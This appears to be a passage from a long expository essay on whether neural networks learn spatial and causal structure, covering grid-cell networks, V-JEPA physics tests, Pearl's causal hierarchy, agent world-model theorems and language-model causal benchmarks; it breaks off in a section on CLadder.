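In all these simulations, the designers programmed the search for shared changes. *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz, 2019) tested whether a neural network would learn a spatial layout when trained only to predict its next visual input.

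They simulated a three-segment arm with a small camera, in a room full of random objects. One part of their network, the encoder, turned the arm's three motor settings m into three other numbers, h. Another part received the current image and the values of h for the current and next motor settings, and predicted the next image:

predicted image = predict(h(m now), h(m next), image now)

The network was trained only to reduce the squared error of this prediction, not to make h resemble a map. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz then compared h with the camera's true position. They did 50 runs with each of three kinds of training experience, and repeated everything in a simpler grid world.

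When the room moved at random between the two images, the network could not predict well. The layout it learned was arbitrary in the grid world but still roughly right in the room, because the walls limited what the camera could view at each motor setting. When the arm stretched to the right, the far left of the room was never in view, so the network could infer something about the camera's position from what was usually in view.

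When the room stayed still throughout, the network put neighbouring positions close together but distorted the distances. It could also confuse places that looked alike. The network got the distances right only when the room stayed still during each pair of images and moved between pairs.

The one-dimensional agent shows why movement of the room helps. In a room that never moves, a network can learn what each place looks like without comparing distances. If the room moves, the same change of image occurs with different pairs of motor settings, just as the agent's steps from 0 to 4 and from 9 to 25 cancelled the same shift. A network that encodes such steps in the same way can use what it learned from one to predict the result of the other.

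This is good evidence that prediction can produce a spatial layout, but the network's design helped. The encoder received only the motor settings, so h could not depend on what was in the room. The design therefore separated the camera's position from what it saw, which was half of what the network had to learn. The camera also couldn't turn, and h represented only the camera's position relative to the base of the arm, not the positions of objects. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz name turning and the positions of objects as the next steps. Laflaquière later found again, in *Emergence of Spatial Coordinates via Exploration* (2020), that an agent could build coordinates with the right dimension and regular distances by learning to predict.

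### Path integration and grid cells

An arm's joints determine where its camera is, but a walking animal's leg movements don't determine where the animal is. It has to remember where it started and add up its movements since then, which is called path integration:

position now = starting position + Σ (velocity × time step)

If an animal walked 3 metres east and then 4 metres north in the dark, and kept perfect track of its movements, it would know the direction of home and that it was 5 metres away. The transformers trained on grid walks did something similar when they averaged the vectors for their moves.

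In 2005, a team led by May-Britt and Edvard Moser reported grid cells in the brains of rats. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a pattern of equilateral triangles across the floor. Researchers already knew of place cells, which typically fire at one place in a room, and head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a particular way. The triangular pattern persists in the dark, which is one reason many neuroscientists think grid cells help an animal track its position from its own movements, a process called path integration.

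Two teams reported in 2018 that artificial networks developed units similar to the brain's grid cells. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei gave recurrent networks the speed and direction of a simulated animal and trained them to report its coordinates. Some units were active at regularly spaced places and others along the walls, although in a square arena the regular pattern was square rather than triangular, as it is in grid cells. Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. About a quarter of the units in one layer became grid-like, but only if the researchers randomly switched off units during training. An agent that used this network could find its way to goals and take shortcuts.

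These results are only limited evidence that a network will develop a coordinate system when it needs one, because neither network had to learn that there was a space to keep track of. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz point out that such work relies on spatial assumptions or hand-designed training objectives. Cueva and Wei trained their network to output the true coordinates, and Banino and colleagues trained theirs to predict the activity of place cells that the researchers had already laid out in space.

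In *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained path-integrating networks with many combinations of settings. The networks almost always learned to track position but almost never developed grid-like units. The exceptions depended on training targets that the researchers had chosen and tuned to produce grids. Schaeffer and colleagues also argued that these targets might not be biologically realistic and that the resulting units lacked key properties of real grid cells.

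Ben Sorscher and colleagues, whose earlier work was among the studies criticized, replied that their theory correctly predicts when grids appear and when they don't. The theory resembles the explanation of why language models arrange months in a circle. The similarity between two simulated place cells depends only on the distance between the places they respond to, so the patterns that best reproduce all the cells are waves across the floor.

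Which wavelength is strongest depends on the shape of the target. If each place cell's target is a simple bump, longer waves always contribute more, so no particular spacing stands out. Suppose instead that it is a narrow bump of width σ₁ minus a broader bump of width σ₂ with the same total. A wave of frequency k then has the strength

exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

This is close to zero for very long and very short waves and largest in between. If σ₂ is twice σ₁, the strongest wave is about 6.5σ₁ long.

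The theory also explains why waves of this length, which can run in any direction, combine into a triangular pattern. Two waves at right angles, each varying between −1 and 1, add up to a square pattern with peaks of 2 and troughs of −2. Three such waves at 60 degrees to each other can add up to a triangular pattern with peaks of 3 and troughs of only −1.5. Roughly speaking, the triangular pattern better suits units whose activations can't be negative.

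The calculation helps Sorscher's case because it shows that grids do not appear by accident. But it also illustrates the objection, since the grid's spacing follows from σ₁, which the researcher chooses. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answer the reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, repeating that researchers insert the grids through mechanisms unrelated to path integration. They seem to be right on the narrow point that learning to track position is not enough to produce grids.

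Other objectives can produce grids too. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) obtained them with a constraint that makes equal movements of the animal produce equal changes in the network's activations. Schaeffer and some colleagues also produced grids of several spacings by training networks to represent space well in other respects. Grid cells may therefore be a good way to encode position rather than something every system that tracks position will develop.

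The dispute matters less than it may seem for whether networks can represent space, because a network without grid-like units can still encode its position. Researchers would detect this with a probe.

### Spatial cells in young rats

Learning would be a poor explanation of these cells if rats had all of them before they ever explored. Two teams, led by Rosamund Langston and Tom Wills, tested this in 2010 by recording from rat pups as they first explored outside the nest, at about two and a half weeks old. Head-direction cells already worked much as they do in adults. Place cells were present but became more stable and precise over the following weeks. Stable grid cells took longer to appear. Langston's team found rudimentary grid cells at first, and Wills's team found stable ones some days later.

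A rat has a sense of direction before it has much experience of moving through open space, and this may help it build the rest of its representation of space. The artificial networks started from a similar point. Cueva and Wei gave their network the animal's direction as an input, so it never had to learn which way it was facing. They found that units responding to walls appeared earlier in training than grid-like units, and compared this order with studies of young rats.

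The results from the pups are mixed evidence that spatial structure is innate. Pups turn their heads and crawl about the nest before they leave it, so their head-direction cells could have learned something from those movements. Grid cells might develop late because they need experience, or because that part of the brain matures late. Kant's claim was not about what is present at birth, although the pups are sometimes taken as evidence for it.

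### Possible and impossible events

A creature could have an excellent sense of place and still not understand that a ball continues to exist behind a screen. Psychologists test whether babies understand this by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring which they look at longer. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta adapted the method to V-JEPA, a network trained on ordinary videos with parts hidden. V-JEPA predicts the activations that another network would compute for the hidden parts, rather than their pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves.

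The researchers measured V-JEPA's "surprise" at each video by how far its predicted activations were from the actual ones. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and counted how often the impossible one produced more surprise. Random guessing would pick the impossible video half the time.

One of the benchmarks they used, IntPhys, is designed so that a network can't succeed by spotting one odd frame. A scene starts with or without a ball, a screen then hides the spot, and the scene ends with or without a ball. The video is possible if the ball is there at both times or at neither, and impossible if it vanishes or appears from nowhere. Each beginning and each ending occurs equally often in possible and impossible videos, so a network has to connect what the video shows before the screen hides the spot with what it shows afterwards.

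V-JEPA's accuracy was about 98 per cent on IntPhys, but only 66 and 62 per cent on two other benchmarks. It did well when an object vanished or changed shape, but much worse on collisions and on events where it had to remember an earlier fact, such as whether a container had a bottom. Networks that predicted pixels, and language models that took video as input, were closer to chance. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system does not need built-in knowledge of objects to acquire some understanding of them.

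That conclusion seems fair for simple scenes. Later in 2025, Florian Bordes and others at Meta released a harder benchmark, IntPhys 2, with more realistic and varied scenes. Most of the models they tested performed near chance, while people were nearly always right. A network's understanding that objects last should not depend much on how cluttered the scene is, so V-JEPA may have learned something narrower about the kinds of scene in the easier test.

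### Imitating similar cases

V-JEPA only has to detect that something is wrong, while a video generator has to produce what happens next, frame by frame. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a related distinction between implicit world models, which contain predictive information in their activations, and explicit ones, which a system can run forward to simulate the future.

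Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested in 2024 whether video generators learn physical laws. They trained generators on simple simulated videos of balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell, so that they could compare each generated motion with the correct one. The generators were almost perfect on new videos with speeds and sizes like those in training. They made large errors when the speeds or sizes were outside the training range, and neither more data nor larger networks fixed this.

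Kang and colleagues concluded from the errors that the generators imitate the most similar training case, matching by colour first, then size, speed and shape. If the training videos contained only slow and fast balls, a ball of medium speed tended to speed up or slow down until it matched one of them. The researchers also trained a generator on squares of one colour and balls of another. When they then started a video with a ball in the squares' colour, the ball turned into a square.

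When the video generator turns a ball into a square, it clearly fails to represent a lasting object. Kant's mark requires a system to represent a change as a change *in* the same thing, but the generator seems to have altered the object's shape to make the video look familiar. Othello-GPT also relied on many narrow rules, but it combined them well enough to handle boards it could not have seen in training.

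These results are compatible with V-JEPA's. A network can detect that a ball has vanished by predicting that things will stay roughly as they were, even if it can't predict how fast a ball should fall. Kang's generators also learned from a few kinds of moving shape, whereas V-JEPA learned from varied natural video. Commercial generators train on far more video than either, so it is hard to tell which cases fall outside their training data, as it is with language models.

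### Watching and moving

Poincaré thought a motionless being could never acquire the idea of space, but V-JEPA learned from videos without moving. A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, which Terekhov and O'Regan cite, supports Poincaré. Held and Hein raised pairs of kittens mostly in the dark. In the light, one kitten walked around while a mechanism carried the other in a basket along a similar path, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked put out their paws as they approached a surface and avoided an apparent drop, while the kittens that had been carried did neither. The carried kittens learned to do both after a few days of moving freely.

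The basket kittens may have lacked only the link between what they saw and how to move, not all knowledge of space. A video also contains the results of movement, since someone carried the camera. When a camera pans left and then right, the original view comes back, so a network could learn that some changes are reversible even though it did not cause them. Sminchisescu (2026) argues in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception* that passive video can reveal a good deal about the structure of the world for this reason, while a system that chooses where to look can also gather the evidence it lacks.

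Sminchisescu, a Google DeepMind researcher giving his own opinion, wrote in September 2026 that perceptual systems still don't reliably maintain a model of the world that persists through time. He thinks video generators have learned regularities about motion and persistence, but in a form that other parts of a system can't easily use. He also warns against mistaking a long input for a memory. A model that can process an hour of video can look back at any moment in that hour, but once the video leaves its input, it may have no record of a ball hidden behind a screen.

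## Can causal structure be learned from observation in principle?

A system that learns from recorded data can't act to find out what would happen. With enough data, it could learn how often any events occur together, but in general that isn't enough to work out what causes what. Adding assumptions or experiments can make this possible.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with examples from medicine. Seeing covers what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. Doing covers whether a headache will go away if someone takes an aspirin. Imagining covers whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

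To see how observing differs from intervening, suppose two dogs live in neighbouring gardens. Let X be whether the first dog barks on a given evening and Y whether the second does. An observer who keeps a record finds that both bark on 40 per cent of evenings, neither barks on 40 per cent, and each barks alone on 10 per cent.

Three explanations predict exactly the same record. In the first, X causes Y, so the first dog barks independently and the second copies it with probability 0.8. In the second, Y causes X in the same way. In the third, neither dog affects the other, but a fox passes on half of all evenings, and each dog separately responds to whether the fox is there with about 89 per cent reliability. Their predictions differ only about what would happen if an owner told one of the dogs to bark.

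| | X causes Y | Y causes X | Fox causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| See X bark: chance that Y barks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Make X bark: chance that Y barks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Make Y bark: chance that X barks | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Each explanation is a causal model, with a set of variables, an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and a rule for each variable, called its mechanism, that computes its value from its causes and from chance. Intervening on a variable replaces its mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Pearl writes P(Y | X) for the probability of Y after seeing X, and P(Y | do(X)) for its probability after somebody sets X. If Y causes X, then when somebody tells the first dog to bark, its barking no longer depends on the second dog, so P(Y | do(X)) is only 0.5.

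Even a complete set of experiments can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose the owners of two dogs have established that the first dog's barking causes the second dog to bark. The second dog might copy the first on 60 per cent of evenings and bark or stay quiet at random on the rest. Or it might copy the first on 80 per cent of evenings and do the opposite on the other 20 per cent. Either way, it barks with probability 0.8 if the first dog barks and 0.2 if the first dog stays quiet. Now suppose both dogs barked last night, and the owners want to know whether the second would have stayed quiet if the first had. If the second dog always either copies or does the opposite, it must have been copying, so it would certainly have stayed quiet. If it sometimes barks at random, the probability that it would have stayed quiet is 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent. No experiment can decide between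 these answers, because nobody can rerun last night with the first dog quiet.

Mixing up the levels could lead to deadly treatment decisions. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and a drug helps them but harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients get. The drug appears very effective because 74 per cent of those who take it survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. But 25 per cent of patients would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The doctors were still choosing their patients well, since the drug would have saved only about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died.

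### The causal hierarchy theorem

The example of the dogs is typical. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in their causal hierarchy theorem that complete knowledge at one of Pearl's levels is almost never enough to answer every question at the next.

More precisely, the theorem covers every possible causal model of a finite set of variables, including models with hidden common causes such as the fox. If M is the true model, doing *collapses* to seeing when every model that makes the same predictions as M about observations also makes the same predictions about interventions. Imagining collapses to doing when every model that agrees with M about all interventions also agrees about what would have happened otherwise. According to the theorem, the models for which either collapse happens have measure zero, so a model picked at random has probability zero of being one of them.

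There are exceptions. If the second dog did whatever the first dog did on every evening of an experiment, the owners would know what it would have done last night. But this requires the probability of the dogs matching to be exactly 1, and even at 0.999 the owners could not be certain.

The theorem concerns a learner that already knows every probability at its own level, so more data or faster computation wouldn't help. It doesn't imply that causal knowledge is impossible, because it covers only learners that assume nothing about the mechanisms. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for the same point is "no causes in, no causes out".

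"Measure zero" depends on how one spreads probability over the possible models, and it's unclear why nature would pick models at random. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, avoided this problem by proving that the exceptional models are also "meager", a kind of negligibility defined without probabilities over models. It follows that no statistical test could confirm that the world is one of the exceptions. An assumption strong enough to let a learner infer from experiments what would have happened otherwise therefore can't, in general, be checked against those experiments.

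Ibeling and Icard also show that knowing the order of events in time isn't enough to escape the theorem. An observer who noticed that the first dog always barks before the second could rule out that Y causes X, but not that the fox causes both to bark, because the first dog may have better hearing. So even a system that had solved the problem of Kant's house and ship, and knew the true order of every event, could still be wrong about which events caused which.

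### Assumptions that make up the difference

Knowing where the arrows are is often enough to get from seeing to doing. In the drug example, suppose the hospital's records also included each patient's resistance, r, and the official knew that resistance was the only thing that affected both treatment and survival. She could then calculate

P(survive | do(drug)) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(survive | drug, r)

from the records. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives and no other patient who takes it does, so the answer is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25. That is the correct figure, and she got it without treating anyone.

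*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information a learner needs, beyond observations, to determine the results of all interventions. For n yes-or-no variables, this amount can grow in proportion to n². A learner that knows all the causal arrows needs no extra information, provided every combination of values sometimes occurs. If there are hidden common causes, however, even a learner that knows the arrows between the variables it can observe still needs an amount proportional to n.

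A learner can sometimes find the direction of causal arrows from observation too, if it assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no two influences cancel out exactly. Suppose burnt toast and a low battery each set off a smoke alarm, and someone records all three for years. In the records, the toast and the battery are unrelated to each other, but each is related to the alarm. If the alarm caused both, or if one affected the other through the alarm, the toast and the battery would be related as well. So the arrows must point from the toast and the battery to the alarm.

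Observing just two variables can be enough to tell which causes the other if the mechanism has the right form. Suppose X is the roll of a die and Y is that roll plus the result of a coin toss, 0 or 1. The uncertainty about Y is the same whatever the die showed, but the uncertainty about X depends on Y. If Y is 1, the die must have shown 1, but if Y is 4, it could have shown 3 or 4. A learner that assumes the effect equals some function of the cause plus unrelated noise can therefore conclude that X causes Y. Ibeling and Icard cite a general result of this kind, that observation determines the whole model if there are no hidden common causes and every effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise that does not follow a bell curve.

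This trick doesn't work for the dogs, because "Y copies X on 80 per cent of evenings" and "X copies Y on 80 per cent of evenings" have the same form. Where it does work, the learner can be no more confident in the causal direction than in the assumption. An engineer who builds in that assumption gives the learner an inductive bias about causes.

### Finding the variables

All of this assumes that someone has already divided the world into variables such as "first dog barks". A camera supplies only the brightness of thousands of pixels, none of which individually represents a dog. Painting over a pixel would change the image without intervening on anything in the garden. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) points out that most research on causation starts with the variables given, and uses the term "causal representation learning" for the task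 of discovering them from raw data.

Researchers hope that a learner with the right variables would have less to relearn when something changed. If each part of its model corresponded to one mechanism in the world, the learner would need to update only one part when one mechanism changed.

The obstacle is that the data may fit many sets of variables equally well. Researchers call a hidden structure identifiable if an unlimited amount of data of a given kind would determine it, except for harmless differences such as the names of the variables. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that independent factors are not identifiable from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Imagine pictures of a ball that varies in size, z₁, and in brightness, z₂, where the two are unrelated and each follows the same bell curve around zero. Now define

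u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

If size and brightness are independent and follow the same bell curve, plotting them against each other gives a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ are therefore also independent and follow the same bell curve. A network that used u₁ and u₂ to describe each picture could reproduce all the pictures in the right proportions, but both variables would mix size with brightness. If the factors don't follow bell curves, one can stretch the scale of each until it does, rotate, and undo the stretching. This gives infinitely many mixed descriptions for any set of two or more independent, continuously varying factors.

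Locatello's team also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven datasets, and found no reliable way to identify, without labels, the ones that had separated the factors well. Networks may still separate factors, but when they do, it is partly because something biased them toward that description.

Interventions can remove the ambiguity. In 2023, Kartik Ahuja and colleagues proved a theorem about a learner that knows how many hidden variables there are. It also knows that each picture is a polynomial function of them, and that different values always give different pictures. If the hidden variables vary freely enough, and the learner can compress and reconstruct all the pictures with a polynomial of the same degree, then each number in its compressed description must have the form

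û = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + c

Suppose the learner also has a batch of pictures taken while something held z₁ fixed and the other variables kept varying. It requires one of its numbers, û, to stay constant across this batch. If a₂ were not zero, û would change whenever z₂ did, so a₂ must be zero, and so must every other weight except a₁. That leaves û = a₁z₁ + c, which is the true variable rescaled and shifted by a constant. With one such batch for each variable, the learner can isolate all of them.

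The theorem leaves the variables' names, units and zero points undetermined, which does no harm. Once the learner has the variables, it can compare the batches to see which others respond when one is held still, and so begin to work out the causal arrows. But the assumptions are demanding. Something must hold exactly one hidden variable still at a time, and the learner must know which pictures belong to the same batch. Chandler Squires and colleagues proved the same year that even when all the relationships are weighted sums, leaving out the intervention on a single hidden variable can make different causal models indistinguishable.

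Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, doubt that learners in complicated environments should aim for guarantees like these. People manage with incomplete causal models that are good enough for the task. They also don't normally tackle the hard problem of inferring causes from passive records, because they can intervene, for example by flipping a switch and watching the light. An animal that holds a stone still while everything around it moves gets data close to one of Ahuja's batches, though nobody has shown that this case satisfies the polynomial assumption.

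### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Another approach is to work out, from how well an agent behaves, what it must have learned. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that make good decisions after their surroundings change. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To judge who is most at risk there without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms.

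They proved that if an agent makes the best decision after every change in a very large set, someone who knows only its decisions and what it is trying to achieve can work out the causal model. A bet on the dogs shows the main idea. Suppose the agent bets each evening on whether the second dog will bark. A correct "yes" pays £2 and a correct "no" pays £1, so "yes" is the better bet if the probability of barking is above one third. The agent learns that the first dog's owner will make it bark, and that the second dog will be free to bark with probability q but otherwise muzzled. If p is the chance that the second dog barks when free, the agent should switch from "no" to "yes" at

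q = 1/(3p)

An observer gradually raises q and watches for the switch. A switch at about 0.42 means that p is 0.8, so making the first dog bark matters, while a switch at about 0.67 means that p is 0.5. The observer has learned the result of an intervention on the dogs just by watching bets. The full proof does this for one variable at a time, holding the others fixed. It starts with the variables that affect the payoff and works backwards to their causes, then to the causes of those.

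The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its bets could earn up to 10 pence an evening less than the best ones, a switch at 0.42 would still show that p lies between 0.72 and 0.88. If they could earn up to 50 pence less, p could be anything from 0.4 to 1, and the observer would no longer know whether the first dog matters. Richens and Everitt proved in general that when the agent's losses are small, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to them, and that weak causal links may be missing from the model. They also proved the converse, that an agent with a good causal model can make good decisions after such changes.

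The least realistic part of the theorem is the number of changes the agent must cope with. These include changes to every variable that matters to its payoff, even variables it never observes, and random mixtures of those changes. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each of which can be set to yes, set to no or left alone, there are about 3.5 billion combinations before any mixing, far too many to test. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have still learned part of the causal model, but the theorem doesn't specify which part.

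The result is also somewhat circular. An agent that responds correctly to every intervention has, in effect, answered every question about the effects of interventions, so it isn't surprising that its answers contain a causal model. It is more surprising that observing a single kind of decision is enough to reveal the causal relations among variables the observer never measures. The theorem in this form covers only decisions that don't change the surroundings, such as bets and diagnoses. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that later work has extended it to some decisions that do change them.

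The theorem doesn't show how to produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined, and so can't adapt to all these changes. An agent trained only on the record of the dogs' barking might bet correctly after an owner intervened, but only if its inductive biases happened to favour the right causal direction.

### What a general agent must have learned

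In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They proved less than that, since a "model" in their sense could be a rule that does the same thing in every situation. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result for an agent that can pursue many different goals in a single environment.

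The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can observe all of them and can reach any state from any other. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate these probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with an unknown probability p on each push. An experimenter offers it a choice of two goals for 100 pushes: have the door open at most k times, or have it open more than k times. The robot must commit to one goal with its first action. If p is 0.3, a perfect robot will choose "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 onwards, because 30 is the median number of openings. The experimenter can therefore estimate p without watching the door, by finding the k at which the robot's choice switches and dividing it by 100.

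For an imperfect agent, let n be the number of steps in the longest goals it can handle, and let δ be the largest share of the best possible success rate that it gives up. The error in the estimate of p is then at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A hundred pushes make a goal of 201 steps, since the robot has to return to the door each time. With p = 0.3, the error is at most 0.046 for a perfect robot and 0.065 for one that succeeds only half as often as it could. So even a fairly incompetent agent must have good information about its environment if its goals are long enough. This doesn't hold for rare events. If the door opened once in 1,000 pushes, the error could be about 0.003, three times the probability, so the robot could do well without knowing whether the door ever opens.

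An agent's competence shows that it has a predictive model of its environment only if its goals extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goals concern only the next state may have no such model. For example, it can choose perfectly between pushing and kicking a door if it knows which is more likely to work, even if it doesn't know how likely either is.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and shows that goals with only two alternatives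 are enough.

The theorem shows that an agent "contains" a model in the sense that its choices determine the probabilities, so an outsider with enough patience could calculate them. The calculation follows the same procedure for every agent and every environment, so unlike a flexible probe, it can't have picked up the answer from training examples. But, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't follow that the agent uses the probabilities to plan. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal would contain a model in this sense too. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* adds that both theorems depend on extracting the model by telling the agent about different goals or changes and comparing its responses. An agent that had to work out its situation for itself would need to carry the information in its memory.

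The model is also incomplete as a causal model. It covers what will probably follow each of the agent's own actions, but if two things change in the same step, it usually doesn't determine which caused the other. Kant's example of a lead ball making a hollow in a cushion is one such case. A robot whose only relevant actions were to put the whole arrangement together and take it apart could pursue all its goals perfectly without knowing that the ball makes the hollow. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

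### A learner that only reads

The hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out learning about causes by predicting text, even though a system that learns this way never intervenes on the things it reads about. The theorem compares observations and interventions on the same variables, but this system observes words, and some of those words report what happened when people intervened on other things. Suppose it reads in a diary, "I made our dog bark every evening in June, and next door's barked on 24 of the 30." The system has only observed the diary, but the entry is experimental evidence about the dogs. If the first dog had no effect on the second, the second should have barked on around 15 evenings.

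In Lange and Kording's example, more records of who smokes and who gets lung cancer could never have ruled out a hidden trait that causes both. Settling the question took either expert knowledge about which causal models are plausible or a different kind of data, such as experiments or accidents of history that resemble them. A large collection of text includes both. It also includes the labels that Ahuja's learner needed someone to provide, since trial reports normally include who received the drug and why.

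A system that learns from text still has to understand the wording that distinguishes observing an event from causing it. "When our dog barked" and "when I made our dog bark" occur in much the same contexts, and a system that treated them as near-synonyms would predict most words well but lose the distinction it needs to learn causes. The system also depends on experiments that other people chose to do and write up, and it can't run the further experiment that would settle its question. People are more likely to report a remedy that worked than one that didn't, so a system that simply counted reports would face a new problem of hidden causes, this time in the text.

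The mathematics therefore allows a system to learn causal structure by reading but does not guarantee that it will. The theorems about agents apply however a system was trained, so a language model that chose well after enough different interventions must have learned a causal model. Correct answers to familiar questions are much weaker evidence. For example, a model that has read Schölkopf and colleagues' observation that closing umbrellas does not stop the rain can repeat it without having a causal model of the weather.

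## What do trained models represent of cause and effect?

A model that repeats the remark about umbrellas and rain is recalling a causal fact from text. Recall is easy to confuse with two more demanding abilities. One is inference, or working out causes from new evidence, such as an unfamiliar table of who took a drug and who recovered. The other is having an internal causal model, where the model's activations encode what affects what and its predictions depend on that encoding. A model could recall thousands of causal facts without being able to infer a new one. It could also infer causes by following a step-by-step procedure, without having an internal causal model of the things in question.

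### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues argued in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that language models only recall causal facts from their training text. A scientist could work out that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places. She could also read this on Wikipedia, which is roughly how a language model learns it.

Their main example is that countries with higher chocolate consumption have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth leads to both. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. Each rich country has a 50 per cent chance of eating a lot of chocolate and a separate 50 per cent chance of having many laureates, while poor countries never have either. A quarter of all countries have many laureates, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. But making a country eat a lot of chocolate would leave its chance of having many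 laureates at a quarter.

Figures for chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates alone would not reveal that wealth leads to both, but a sentence saying so would. Zečević and colleagues conjectured that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because its training text contained the causal fact. They tested only how well the models answered, because testing the conjecture directly would have required finding the relevant facts in the training data.

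In the same year, Emre Kıcıman and others were more optimistic. They reported that language models did well on existing causal benchmarks, and suggested using the models' knowledge of real-world causes as a starting point for causal analysis. The two views are largely compatible, because a model that has only read that altitude affects temperature can still give an analyst a good first guess. But correct answers about familiar things can't show whether the model recalled the answers or inferred them.

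Zečević and colleagues included some questions about unfamiliar things, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. They asked 20 questions about chains of up to ten letters. GPT-3 got 45 per cent right, less than the 75 per cent it would have scored by always answering "yes". GPT-4 got all 20 right, but the researchers suspected that it had trained on an earlier version of their paper. They did not raise this suspicion about six questions on invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, which GPT-4 also got right.

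The conjecture seems false if it is about particular facts, because no training text would have contained facts about what Quab causes. GPT-4 had surely learned the general pattern "if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z", as a defender could point out, but applying that pattern to new cases is a simple kind of reasoning that a parrot can't do. The model didn't have to infer a cause from evidence, though, because the questions included every causal link.

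### From correlation to causation

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a benchmark designed to test causal inference without relying on recalled facts. Its questions use letters instead of real things. They state which variables correlate and which are independent, and that there are no hidden variables. The model has to decide whether a causal claim follows.

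For example, suppose that A correlates with B, B correlates with C, and A is independent of C given B. This last condition means that A and C are unrelated among cases where B has the same value. Does it follow that A directly causes B?

One can answer using a standard method called the PC algorithm. Start by drawing a line between every pair of variables, then erase the line between A and C, because they are independent once B is fixed. This leaves A–B–C, and three sets of arrows fit the evidence:

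A → B → C, A ← B ← C, A ← B → C

A causes B only in the first of the three sets of arrows, so the claim doesn't follow. If the words "given B" are removed, A and C are independent without holding anything fixed. That rules out all three sets, since each would make A and C correlate. Only A → B ← C is left, the pattern of the toast and the battery that each set off the smoke alarm, so the claim that A directly causes B now follows. A model can answer both versions correctly only if its answer depends on whether the words "given B" are there.

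The benchmark has about 208,000 such questions, with up to six variables. The claim follows in only 19 per cent of them, so a model that always output "no" would be right 81 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often use the F1 score, which is high only if a model classifies as valid most of the valid claims and few of the invalid ones.

Jin and colleagues tested 17 language models on a causal reasoning benchmark and found that all did little better than guessing. After further training on the benchmark, the models did well on similar questions. One older model, RoBERTa-Large, reached an F1 score of 95 per cent on the original test questions after such training, according to *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025). But the models failed when Jin and colleagues renamed the variables or rephrased the text, which suggests that they had probably learned something about the wording of the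 questions.

Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, had more success without further training. They asked the model one question for each step of the PC algorithm and included its earlier answers in the next prompt. Five language models did better this way, and the results held up when the researchers changed names and wording. These models could therefore carry out the steps of causal inference better than they could choose them. The results are too old to show whether newer models, trained to write out long chains of reasoning, can do both.

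### High scores on CLadder

More recent results come from tests on CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and others released in 2023. It covers Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning, which are seeing, doing and imagining otherwise. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains, each question starts as a causal graph and a query. A program calculates the correct answer, and a template turns the problem into ordinary language.

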